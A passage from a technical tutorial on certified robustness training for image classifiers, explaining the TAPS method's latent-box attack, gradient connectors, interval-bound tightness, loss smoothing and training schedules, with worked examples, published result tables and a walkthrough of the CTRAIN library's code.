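Each attack step passes only through the attacked segment, so it takes less compute than a PGD step on the input. Any neuron that IBP proves to be off has the interval $[0,0]$, so the attack cannot change its value.

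In the example network, with the cut after $z$, a perfect attack on the square $[0,2]\times[0,2]$ ends at $(2,2)$, the corner that no permitted input produces.

| Estimate | Point | $d$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | $z=(2,1)$ | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| TAPS, perfect attack | $z=(2,2)$ | +0.5 | 0.97 |
| TAPS, attack from $(1.2,0.4)$ | $z=(2,0)$ | −1.5 | 0.20 |
| IBP | no single point | +2.5 | 2.58 |

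The TAPS loss cannot exceed the IBP loss, because IBP's bound on the attacked segment holds for every point of the box, including the one where the attack ends. There is no similar guarantee about how the TAPS loss compares with the true worst-case loss, as the third row of the table shows.

That attack starts at $z=(1.2,0.4)$ with a step size of 0.5. There, $z_1+z_2$ is below 2, so $u_1$ is off and only $u_2=z_1-z_2$ contributes to the gradient. The first step raises $z_1$ and lowers $z_2$ to give $(1.7,-0.1)$, which is clipped to $(1.7,0)$. The second step gives $(2.2,-0.5)$, which is clipped to $(2,0)$, where $d=-1.5$.

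The input to the ReLU for $u_1$ is now exactly 0. If the software sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, the gradient still points towards a larger $z_1$ and a smaller $z_2$, but the box allows neither, so the attack stays there and returns a loss of 0.20, less than half the true 0.47. With a derivative of 1, the attack would have moved along the edge of the box to $(2,2)$.

With small enough steps, an attack that starts anywhere in the half of the square where $z_1+z_2>2$ reaches $+0.5$. An attack that starts in one of the remaining quarters ends at $(2,0)$ with $-1.5$, and in the other quarter the gradient is zero, so the attack stays at $-3.5$. A single run from a random start therefore overestimates the worst case half the time and underestimates it the other half. The average loss over all starts is about 0.54, fairly close to the true 0.47, although no single run returns a value near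 it. This is partly luck, but it illustrates how the two errors can cancel over many images and passes through the data.

To train both segments on this loss, TAPS uses a gradient connector to pass gradients back through the attack to the box's bounds. In practice, TAPS also multiplies the loss by the IBP loss to make the trained network easier to certify.

### One attack for each wrong class

With only two classes, raising the loss and raising the one logit difference amount to the same thing. With more classes, the attack can either maximize the loss as a whole or maximize each wrong class's logit difference separately. Mao and colleagues call the first option single-estimator PGD. Its loss is

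$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{single}}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}=\max_{\hat z\in[\underline z,\overline z]}\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}\exp\big(f_C(\hat z)_i-f_C(\hat z)_y\big)\Big)$$

TAPS uses the second option, multi-estimator PGD, which moves the maximum inside the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}\exp\Big(\max_{\hat z\in[\underline z,\overline z]}f_C(\hat z)_i-f_C(\hat z)_y\Big)\Big)$$

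Each wrong class now has its own attack and its own latent adversarial example. On a ten-class dataset that means nine attacks per image.

As Mao and colleagues note on their conference poster, a single attack can miss a misclassification even when it finds the exact maximum of the loss. Suppose there are two wrong classes, and the latent region contains points with these three pairs of logit differences:

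| Logit differences | Loss | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1.03 | yes |
| (0.2, −3) | 0.82 | no |
| (−3, 0.2) | 0.82 | no |

A perfect single attack returns the first pair, because two wrong logits just below the right one give a higher loss than one logit just above it. The network classifies that point correctly, so the attack does not reveal that two of the three points are misclassified. Separate attacks find a maximum of 0.2 for each wrong class, and TAPS combines these into the pair (0.2, 0.2), with a loss of 1.24.

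No point in the region produces (0.2, 0.2). The pair is the worst corner of the smallest box around the possible outputs. The network classifies the whole latent region correctly exactly when the maximum for every wrong class is below zero, so if the attacks are perfect, the signs of the pair show whether the region contains a misclassified point.

Taking the worst value for each class also makes the loss higher than a perfect single attack would, so multi-estimator training regularizes somewhat more. IBP combines classes in the same way, but with looser values.

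Mao and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, using the seven-layer network and three split points.

| ReLU layers attacked | Single: standard (%) | Single: certified (%) | Multi: standard (%) | Multi: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.47 | none reported | 97.94 | 93.62 |
| 3 | 98.56 | 92.91 | 98.63 | 93.03 |
| 6 | 98.88 | 92.41 | 98.88 | 92.70 |

With one ReLU layer in the attacked segment, single-estimator training collapsed in every attempt, and standard accuracy after the last epoch was 31.47%. The cause is unclear. Where both versions trained properly, separate attacks gained only 0.12 and 0.29 points, or 12 and 29 of the 10,000 test images, and differences that small could come from the random seed. Stability is the stronger argument for separate attacks, since the collapse occurred in the setting with the highest certified accuracy in the table.

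### How strong the attack has to be

A practitioner must also choose the number of attack steps and restarts, and the computation grows with both. Mao and colleagues varied them on MNIST at 0.3. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Attack steps | 1 restart | 3 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.22 / 93.36 | 98.22 / 93.47 |
| 5 | 97.90 / 93.15 | 97.90 / 93.55 |
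| 20 | 97.94 / 93.62 | 97.99 / 93.52 |
| 100 | 97.94 / 93.46 | 97.99 / 93.55 |

Plain IBP training in the same paper reached 97.60% standard and 93.15% certified accuracy. A single attack step does better on both measures. Mao and colleagues see a slight trend for stronger attacks to raise certified accuracy and lower standard accuracy. Standard accuracy does drop between one step and five, but the trend in certified accuracy is hard to make out, because with one restart, five steps gave the worst result and only matched IBP, while 100 steps did worse than 20. All eight certified figures are within half a percentage point of each other.

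A stronger attack does not always make the estimate more accurate. In the example network, keeping the best of three random starts raises the chance of reaching $+0.5$ from one half to seven eighths. The average loss rises from 0.54 to about 0.87, further from the true 0.47, because the attack more often reaches the corner of the box that no input can produce. In TAPS, the strength of the attack therefore partly determines how heavily training regularizes the network.

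*CTBENCH* offers one explanation for why weak attacks suffice. In it, Mao and colleagues estimated how many ReLUs switch on or off as the input moves within the ball. Each switch changes the gradient of the loss and can make a gradient step go the wrong way. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, sampling found switches in 1.00% of a TAPS-trained network's neurons, and interval bounds showed that the true share is at most 1.68%. With so few switches, the first gradient usually points the right way. Mao and colleagues describe this finding as consistent with the practice of training with a weak single-step attack, which gives similar results to strong attacks with less computation.

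Both results leave some doubt about larger attacked segments. The sampling covered real inputs, not the unreachable points in the latent box. The accuracies in the table match those for one attacked ReLU layer, where the attack's search is easy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS attacks five ReLU layers, and a one-step attack could fall further short of the maximum loss.

### Why the latent region is a box

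A zonotope would remove much of the overestimate, and all of it in the example network. But COLT computes its zonotopes in layers whose weights are already fixed, while TAPS has to train the weights that determine the region's shape. Tight bounds have often worked poorly when training has to adjust such weights.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. Beforehand, they measured the tightness of each kind of bound on a normally trained MNIST network by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

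| Bounds | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3: certified (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255: certified (%) | Continuous? | Sensitive to weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 | yes | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 | no | no |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 | no | yes |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 | yes | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory | no | yes |

CROWN encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input. hBox tracks dependence between neurons exactly until it reaches an ambiguous ReLU, which it replaces with an interval. The zonotope row uses the same ReLU rule as COLT. The loosest bounds gave the best result in both columns.

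Jovanović and colleagues prove that when one kind of bound is always tighter than another, the best network certifiable with the tighter bounds is at least as good as the best one certifiable with the looser bounds. A perfect optimizer would therefore never do worse with the tighter bounds. hBox is always tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave worse results, so the trouble must lie in the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make this search harder.

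Discontinuity is easiest to see in CROWN. When a neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1 is ambiguous, CROWN uses either 0 or the line $x+w$ as its lower bound, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper bounds. For $w$ just below 0 it uses 0, and the bound is exact. For $w$ just above 0 it uses the line, which falls to about −1. A tiny change in $w$ can therefore shift the bound by about 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

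Zonotope bounds have no such jumps, but they do have the second property, sensitivity. The ReLU rule multiplies by $\lambda=u/(u-l)$, and both $u$ and $l$ depend on the weights of earlier layers. Each further layer multiplies and adds such fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of polynomials in the weights whose degree grows quickly. For a network with two ReLU layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree when training shifts the first layer's weights along the gradient, though real networks may stay far below it. For IBP the degree is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear along that direction. High-degree ratios can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

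In a further experiment, they deliberately loosened IBP's intervals before each ReLU. One version widened every interval by a constant $\omega$ on each side. The others widened it by an amount that rose from 0 to $\omega$ and then jumped back to 0, a set number of times per unit, which made the bounds tighter on average than the constant version's but discontinuous. At $\omega=1.5$, the constant version certified 77.3% of MNIST images. One jump per unit gave 79.6%, so the gain in tightness outweighed the harm from discontinuity. With 300 jumps the figure fell to 71.9%, and with 1,000 it fell to 11.3%, about what a network that always gives the same answer would achieve. Both tightness and continuity matter, and the balance between them depends on how frequent the jumps are.

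Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds, for example by fixing CROWN's choice of lower line. Each repair tended to damage another property, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

Boxes are therefore a sensible choice for TAPS, because they respond to weight changes continuously and with low sensitivity, and the attack removes some of their looseness in the later layers. However, Mao and colleagues suggest that COLT's use of zonotopes could explain why it has slightly higher standard accuracy than TAPS in some settings.

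### What smoothing has changed

If jumps and local optima are the obstacle, averaging the loss over nearby weights should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss $L(\theta)$ with

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The random vector $\varepsilon$ perturbs the weights, not the image. Unless $L$ grows extremely fast, the averaged loss is provably continuous and has derivatives of every order, and averaging provably makes local optima shallower. A spread $\sigma$ that is too small leaves the bad optima in place, while one that is too large also flattens the good ones.

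This average cannot be computed exactly for a real network, but two methods estimate its gradient. The first, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), evaluates the loss at pairs of weights $\theta+\varepsilon$ and $\theta-\varepsilon$ and moves towards the better of each pair. It requires no derivative of the bounds, but some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The second, RGS (randomized gradient smoothing), averages ordinary gradients at only two perturbed copies of the weights. RGS is up to 40 times faster, but averaging gradients cannot fully account for jumps.

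They applied both to DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with RGS. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of an attack loss and the IBP loss.

| Network | Training | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, 281,000 weights | IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 |
| Five layers, 281,000 weights | DeepPoly | 65.43 | 53.16 |
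| Five layers, 281,000 weights | MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 53.81 |
| Five layers, 281,000 weights | DeepPoly, smoothed | 67.88 | 54.91 |
| Five layers, 1.25 million weights | MTL-IBP | 70.60 | 56.36 |
| Five layers, 1.25 million weights | DeepPoly, smoothed | 72.64 | 59.34 |

Smoothed DeepPoly beats the tuned interval-based method on both networks, by three points of certified accuracy on the wider one. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly is almost eight points ahead of IBP on the smaller network, so the paradox does not hold in every setting. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main comparison only at large radii and certified with the same bounds they used in training, while Balauca and colleagues used a complete verifier.

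At 8/255, training with tighter bounds again did worse than IBP, with smoothed DeepPoly reaching 25.25% certified accuracy on a five-layer network, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised smoothed DeepPoly's accuracy to 29.25%, still slightly below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii need stronger regularization than tight bounds provide.

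Smoothing has not replaced boxes on larger networks, because DeepPoly is too computationally demanding for the seven-layer network that TAPS uses. That network has about 17 million weights on CIFAR-10 and reached 64.41% certified accuracy at 2/255 with MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*, five points above the best smoothed result. Interval bounds remain the most common choice in certified training, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). The smoothing experiments used a sound loss computed through the whole network, so they don't show whether a tighter region would improve TAPS.

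### How close the estimate comes to the worst case

Mao and colleagues present TAPS as a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss. To check this, they trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, small enough to solve exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. The solution gives the true highest logit difference for each test image. They compared this value with estimates from IBP, TAPS, PGD on the input (50 steps and three restarts), and SABR, which runs interval bounds on a small box around an attack point.

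IBP always overestimated and input PGD always underestimated, as they must. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, but its errors went in both directions and varied widely between images. TAPS's mean error was a fifth of SABR's, and its errors varied the least. The main comparison used a TAPS-trained network, which could have favoured TAPS, but the ranking was similar on networks trained with the other methods.

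It is unclear how well this result extends to larger networks. The exact solver limits the test to tiny networks, where interval bounds loosen over only a few layers. The test also used a radius of 0.05, one sixth of the 0.3 used in the harder MNIST benchmark, so few ReLUs were ambiguous. In a seven-layer network at a large radius, both the intervals and the attack can have larger errors, and these may not grow at the same rate. The balance between them also depends on the split point, which has few possible positions in the tiny networks tested.

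A more precise estimate of the worst-case loss also doesn't guarantee a better network. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) studied losses, including SABR's, in which one setting moves the estimate gradually from an attack's result up to IBP's. The setting that came closest to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily produce the best network. The *CTBENCH* results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS, whose estimate was more precise on the small network, reached 74.44% standard and 61.27% certified accuracy, while SABR reached 77.86% and 63.61%.

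## Passing gradients through the latent attack

TAPS trains the attacked segment by ordinary backpropagation, because a latent adversarial example $\hat z$ passes through those layers like any other input. The bounded segment's weights affect the loss only through the box's lower and upper bounds, $\underline z$ and $\overline z$, so updating them requires a rule for how $\hat z$ moves when the box changes. Mao and colleagues call such a rule a gradient connector.

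### The gap in the chain rule

With $\theta_E$ for the weights of the bounded segment, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\theta_E}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat z_j}\Big(\frac{\partial\hat z_j}{\partial\underline z_i}\frac{\partial\underline z_i}{\partial\theta_E}+\frac{\partial\hat z_j}{\partial\overline z_i}\frac{\partial\overline z_i}{\partial\theta_E}\Big)$$

Backpropagation through the attacked segment gives $\partial\mathcal L/\partial\hat z_j$, and backpropagation through the IBP formulas gives the derivatives of the bounds with respect to $\theta_E$. The remaining terms in the chain rule are the derivatives of $\hat z$ with respect to the bounds.

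These derivatives are a problem because a search produces $\hat z$. Each step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the sign function is flat everywhere except at 0, where it jumps. Differentiating through the search would therefore miss any change in a step's direction, even though such a change can move $\hat z$ from one side of the box to the other. Mao and colleagues instead use pseudo-gradients, chosen values that backpropagation treats as derivatives. COLT doesn't need them because it freezes the layers that determine the latent region.

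### One factor per neuron

In principle, every bound could affect every coordinate of $\hat z$. For an attack with a single step, almost all of these effects vanish. Let $z^0$ be the starting point and $g_j$ the derivative of the loss with respect to coordinate $j$. The attack returns

$$\hat z_j=\mathrm{clip}\big(z^0_j+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j(z^0)),\ \underline z_j,\ \overline z_j\big)$$

The bounds of another neuron $i$ do not appear in this formula. They can affect $\hat z_j$ only through the starting point, which the attack draws from the box. If the starting point stays fixed, $\partial\hat z_j/\partial\underline z_i=0$ holds exactly for $i\ne j$, and the sum over $j$ reduces to one term. With the factor $\underline q_i$ for the derivative of $\hat z_i$ with respect to its own lower bound,

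$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\underline z_i}=\underline q_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat z_i}$$

The upper bound works the same way. Each neuron then needs only two factors, one for each of its bounds.

When the attack takes several steps, the independence is only approximate. The first step may clip neuron $i$ to its bound. The next step computes $g_j$ at the clipped point, so changing that bound can change the direction in which neuron $j$ moves. Mao and colleagues consider independence a mild assumption for multi-step attacks.

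It can still fail badly on a particular input. In the example network, the attack from $(1.2,0.4)$ with a step size of 0.5 ended at $(2,0)$, where the input to the ReLU for $u_1$ is exactly 0. If the upper bound of $z_1$ were 2.1 instead of 2, the same attack would reach $(2.1,0)$ after two steps. There $u_1$ is on, so the gradient for $z_2$ changes sign, and four more steps take the attack to $(2.1,2)$. Widening the interval of $z_1$ by 0.1 thus moves $\hat z_2$ from 0 to 2 and raises $d$ from −1.5 to 0.8. A connector with one factor per bound passes no gradient from $\hat z_2$ to the bound of $z_1$, so it misses this effect.

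### Binary, linear and rectified linear connectors

The remaining factors depend on where $\hat z_i$ lies between its bounds. Let

$$t=\frac{\hat z_i-\underline z_i}{\overline z_i-\underline z_i}$$

so that $t$ is 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper bound. Mao and colleagues compare three rules:

| Connector | Factor for the lower bound | Factor for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if $t=0$, otherwise 0 | 1 if $t=1$, otherwise 0 |
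| Linear | $1-t$ | $t$ |
| Rectified linear | $\max(0,\,1-t/c)$ | $\max(0,\,1-(1-t)/c)$ |

The constant $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The rectified rule becomes the linear rule at $c=1$ and approaches the binary rule as $c$ goes to 0.

A neuron with bounds 0 and 2 and latent value 0.4 has $t=0.2$. For its lower and upper bounds, the binary rule gives the factors $(0,0)$, the linear rule gives $(0.8,0.2)$, and the rectified rule at $c=0.5$ gives $(0.6,0)$.

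Suppose the loss rises as this neuron's value falls, with $d\mathcal L/d\hat z=-1$. If training could adjust the bounds directly, a gradient step would raise each bound in proportion to its factor. The binary rule would leave both unchanged, so the bounded segment would receive no gradient from this neuron. The linear rule would raise the lower bound, which tightens the box, but also the upper bound, which loosens it. Mao and colleagues consider the second effect undesirable because a value close to one bound should not create a gradient for the opposite one.

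At $c=0.5$, the rectified rule keeps the part of the linear rule's update that narrows the interval and drops the part that shifts it. Its factor for the nearer bound is $|1-2t|$, the difference between the two linear factors. Here both rules would narrow the interval at a rate of 0.6, but the linear rule would also shift the whole interval upwards at a rate of 0.2.

The next table gives the factors for the same neuron at other latent values.

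| Latent value | Binary | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.75$ | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.4 | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.73, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.8 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.47, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The lower bound has a positive factor when $t<c$, and the upper bound when $t>1-c$. If $c$ is below 0.5, neither bound gets a gradient in the middle of the interval, which for this neuron means between 0.6 and 1.4 at $c=0.3$. If $c$ is above 0.5, the ranges overlap, and at $c=0.75$ both bounds get a gradient for any latent value between 0.5 and 1.5. At $c=0.5$ the ranges meet at the midpoint, so every latent value except the midpoint passes a gradient to exactly one bound. On their poster, Mao and colleagues call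 this a "smooth and unique connection".

Another weakness of the binary rule is that an arbitrarily small change in a bound can switch that bound's factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the attack finds a local maximum of the loss at 0.4. The lower bound's factor is 1 if the bound is also 0.4, but drops to 0 if the bound is 0.399. Under the rectified rule with $c=0.5$, the same change lowers the factor only from 1 to about 0.999.

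When the two bounds are equal, $t$ is undefined because its denominator is zero, so Mao and colleagues set both factors to 0.5. At a radius of 0, the bounds are equal whatever the weights are, so their derivatives with respect to the weights are also equal. The two halves then add up to the ordinary gradient, as if the network had no connector. If both bounds are 0 because a neuron's ReLU is off, the choice of factors makes no difference, since the ReLU blocks the gradient.

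All the rules give the same result at a corner of the box. In the example network, a perfect attack ends at the corner $(2,2)$, where the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is about 0.62. If the software sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, $d$ changes by 2 per unit of $z_1$, so the upper bound of $z_1$ gets a gradient of 1.24. IBP computes this bound as $1.5w_1+0.5w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the positive weights on the two inputs, so the gradient is about 1.87 for $w_1$ and 0.62 for $w_2$. A training step lowers both weights, which moves the corner of the box inwards.

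### The connector in code

CTRAIN's *taps* module contains a public implementation. CTRAIN is a library that reimplements TAPS, STAPS and several other certified training methods on top of auto_LiRPA, a package for computing bounds. Its TAPS code works as follows:

1. IBP computes the box, and the software records the operations so that it can differentiate the bounds later.
2. The attack runs on a copy of the bounds without that record. It finds one latent adversarial example per wrong class, and the code then clears any weight gradients left over from the search.
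3. The connector takes the bounds and the examples as inputs and returns the examples unchanged.
4. The examples pass through the attacked segment once more, which gives the loss.
5. In the backward pass, the connector multiplies the gradient at each example by the two factors and passes the products to the bounds.

At $c=0.5$, each latent value from a single attack affects only one bound, but the code sums the contributions of all of an image's latent adversarial examples to each bound. A neuron can therefore still get gradients for both bounds if one attack ends near the bottom of its interval and another near the top.

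The code avoids division by zero with a small tolerance $\tau$, by default 0.00001. With $w$ for the width of the interval, it computes the lower factor, wherever $\hat z_i\le\underline z_i+cw$, as

$$\frac{\max\big(cw-(\hat z_i-\underline z_i),\ \tau/2\big)}{\max(cw,\ \tau)}$$

and sets it to 0 elsewhere. When the bounds are equal, this gives $(\tau/2)/\tau=0.5$, as intended. But $cw$ is also zero when $c=0$, whatever the width, so the code then gives a factor of 0.5 at a bound instead of the binary connector's 1. Anyone who uses CTRAIN to compare connectors should correct this, or the binary rule will pass back only half its gradient. The default is $c=0.5$, which users can change through the setting CTRAIN calls `taps_gradient_link_thresh`.

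### What the rules are derivatives of

The linear connector is an exact derivative if the latent adversarial example keeps its relative position in the box. In that case $t$ is constant, and

$$\hat z_i=(1-t)\,\underline z_i+t\,\overline z_i$$

Differentiating gives $1-t$ and $t$. In COLT's terms, this amounts to holding the noise variables fixed while the region changes shape.

The assumption suits the attack in CTRAIN, which starts each coordinate at a random fraction of its interval and moves it by a fixed fraction of the interval's width at each step. If the random draws stay the same and no gradient sign changes, every point of the search keeps its relative position when the bounds move. The linear rule is then the exact derivative of this attack. It omits only the jumps when a sign changes or the attack picks a different point as the best.

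The binary connector comes from differentiating the last clipping operation while holding the unclipped point $v$ fixed. If $v$ is below the lower bound, clipping returns the lower bound, so the derivative with respect to that bound is 1. If $v$ is strictly inside the interval, clipping returns $v$, so the derivative is 0. If $v$ equals the lower bound, the derivative is undefined, but any value from 0 to 1 is a valid subgradient (a substitute for the derivative), including the 1 that the binary connector uses.

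The rectified rule has no comparable derivation when $c$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Mao and colleagues designed it to avoid the drawbacks of the other two.

The choice of rule would rarely matter if the attack always found the highest loss in the box. Where that maximum lies strictly between a neuron's bounds and the loss is smooth, the slope of the loss in that coordinate is zero, so the factors have no effect. Where the maximum lies at a bound, all three rules give that bound a factor of 1. This matches the envelope theorem, a standard result on how a constrained maximum changes when its constraints move. The rules would then differ only at a kink inside the interval, where the software may return a nonzero slope from one side. The binary rule is correct there, because a small change in the bounds does not affect the maximum.

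The connector matters mainly because real attacks stop short of the maximum. Suppose a coordinate starts at a uniformly random position and moves by a fifth of its interval's width, the default step in CTRAIN's function for computing TAPS bounds. A single step reaches a bound only one time in five. The other four times, the binary rule would give no gradient, although the loss may still be steep there. One-step attacks take little compute and worked well in Mao and colleagues' experiments, but they probably depend on a connector that also passes gradients from inside the box.

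All of these rules give pseudo-gradients. Even the linear rule, which is exact under its assumption, leaves out jumps that can be as large as the one in the example network. CTRAIN's documentation describes its connector as "not a valid gradient with respect to the forward function".

The usual convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent do not apply here. They assume that each update follows, on average, the gradient of one fixed function, but the updates to the bounded segment need not follow the gradient of the TAPS loss or of any other function. Even a very small training step can raise the loss. Mao and colleagues call the optimization problem well-behaved on the basis of the accuracies it produces.

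Programmers often test gradient code by changing a weight slightly and comparing the change in loss with the computed gradient. For the early layers of a TAPS network, the two can disagree even when the code is correct. A better test fixes the box and the latent value and compares the computed factors with the formulas.

### Evidence for the default setting

Mao and colleagues trained networks with different connectors, with $c$ ranging from 0 to 1, and measured their standard accuracy and TAPS accuracy. TAPS accuracy is the share of samples for which the network classifies every latent adversarial example correctly.

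The binary connector did poorly on both measures, even though it is the only one of the three rules that stays correct at interior kinks when the attack is perfect. Getting a gradient to more neurons therefore seems to matter more here than being correct in that ideal case. TAPS accuracy was highest at $c=0.5$, which fits the argument that smaller values leave too many neurons without a gradient and larger values send conflicting gradients to the two bounds.

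The evidence that 0.5 is the best value is weaker. The comparison reports TAPS accuracy, which measures how well training achieved its own objective, but not certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues repeated training only for the best method in each of four settings, so each point in the plot probably comes from a single run. They also report no experiment varying $c$ together with the number of attack steps. A stronger attack leaves fewer coordinates short of their bounds, which could reduce the differences between connectors or change the best value of $c$.

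The IBP loss in the TAPS objective also complicates the comparison, because its gradient reaches the early layers without going through a connector. These layers are therefore still trained when the connector passes back no gradient, and the effect of $c$ may depend on the weight of the IBP loss.

There seems to be no published test of other connectors since then. Mao and colleagues reimplemented TAPS in the *CTBENCH* library, whose documentation lists options for the split point and the TAPS gradient weight but none for the connector. CTRAIN lets users change $c$ but not the shape of the rule. For now, $c = 0.5$ is a reasonable default, and a practitioner with spare compute could compare it with nearby values by certified accuracy on held-out data.

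## Running the training: schedule, interval loss and model selection

A TAPS run starts without a latent attack. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues train for 160 epochs and spend the first 80 on plain IBP training while the perturbation radius grows. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Initialize the weights so that intervals keep roughly the same width from layer to layer.
2. Raise the radius from 0 to its target, training on the IBP loss plus two regularizers.
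3. At the full radius, train on the product of the TAPS loss and the IBP loss, and cut the learning rate twice.
4. Keep the version of the network with the highest TAPS accuracy on validation data.

### Keeping the intervals stable

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) worked out the first two steps for IBP training in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. Earlier schedules were very long, with one CROWN-IBP run taking 2,000 epochs, 900 of them to grow the radius. Shi and colleagues traced this to intervals exploding in an untrained network and IBP training then switching off too many ReLUs.

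A linear layer multiplies interval widths by the absolute values of its weights. In a freshly initialized network, ReLU then halves the widths on average. If each neuron in layer $i$ has $n_i$ inputs, the mean width $\Delta_i$ before the ReLU grows by the factor

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{i-1}]}=\frac{n_i}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W_i|$$

With the widely used Xavier initialization, the factor is $\sqrt{n_i}/4$, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_i$. The mean absolute weight is then $2/n_i$, which makes the factor 1.

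They also add batch normalization after every linear layer except the last. It rescales each neuron's values to a stable mean and variance, using statistics from the unperturbed images in the batch. This moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, which keeps the numbers of always-on and always-off neurons closer to each other.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found two common errors in how earlier code handled these statistics. Some programs split a batch into parts to save memory and used separate statistics for each part. Others ran the attack with statistics averaged over earlier batches but computed the ordinary loss with the current batch's statistics, so the attack and the loss in effect used different networks. The *CTBENCH* code computes the statistics once from each whole batch and uses them throughout.

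### Growing the radius

While the radius grows, two regularizers act on the intervals. The first penalizes layers whose intervals are much wider than the input's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tight}}=\frac{1}{\gamma m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big(0,\ \gamma-\frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden layers, the widths are averages over the current batch, and $\gamma$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. A layer adds to the penalty only when its mean width exceeds $1/\gamma$ times the input's.

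The second regularizer balances the neurons that are on for every permitted input against those that are off for every permitted input. With $c_{ij}$ for the centre of neuron $j$'s interval, let

$$a_i=\frac{\sum_{j\ \mathrm{on}}c_{ij}}{-\sum_{j\ \mathrm{off}}c_{ij}}$$

and let $v_i$ be the corresponding ratio of the two groups' contributions to the layer's variance. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{relu}}=\frac{1}{\gamma m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max\big(0,\gamma-\min(a_i,1/a_i)\big)+\max\big(0,\gamma-\min(v_i,1/v_i)\big)\Big]$$

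so it grows when either group dominates.

Shi and colleagues multiply both regularizers by $\lambda_0(1-\epsilon/\epsilon_{\mathrm{target}})$, which falls to zero as the radius reaches its target. The pseudocode in the TAPS paper has the factor $\epsilon/\epsilon_{\mathrm{target}}$ instead, which would make the regularizers strongest just before they disappear. This is probably a misprint, since Mao and colleagues write that they follow Shi and colleagues on this regularization. *CTBENCH* sets the starting weight $\lambda_0$ to 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 0.2 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

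Shi and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs of IBP training and five runs per setting. Certified accuracy, measured with IBP, was 30.6% without any of them, 33.0% with batch normalization, and 34.4% with all of them. Adding the new initialization to batch normalization alone did not help, but removing it from the full combination lowered certified accuracy by 0.8 points.

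### Multiplying the two losses

Once the radius reaches its target, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Mao and colleagues want every sample to be certifiable with either the TAPS bounds or the IBP bounds. Multiplying the two losses suits this goal because the product is small when either loss is small, whereas a sum is small only when both are.

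Taken literally, the "or" adds little, because the TAPS loss never exceeds the IBP loss and so is small whenever the IBP loss is. The benefit of the product is easier to see in its gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Each loss multiplies the other's gradient. When the latent attack finds only low losses, training does less to narrow the intervals, even if the IBP loss is still high. With a plain sum, training would keep narrowing them, which is how IBP training over-regularizes.

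Mao and colleagues then shift the balance between the two terms with a constant $\alpha$:
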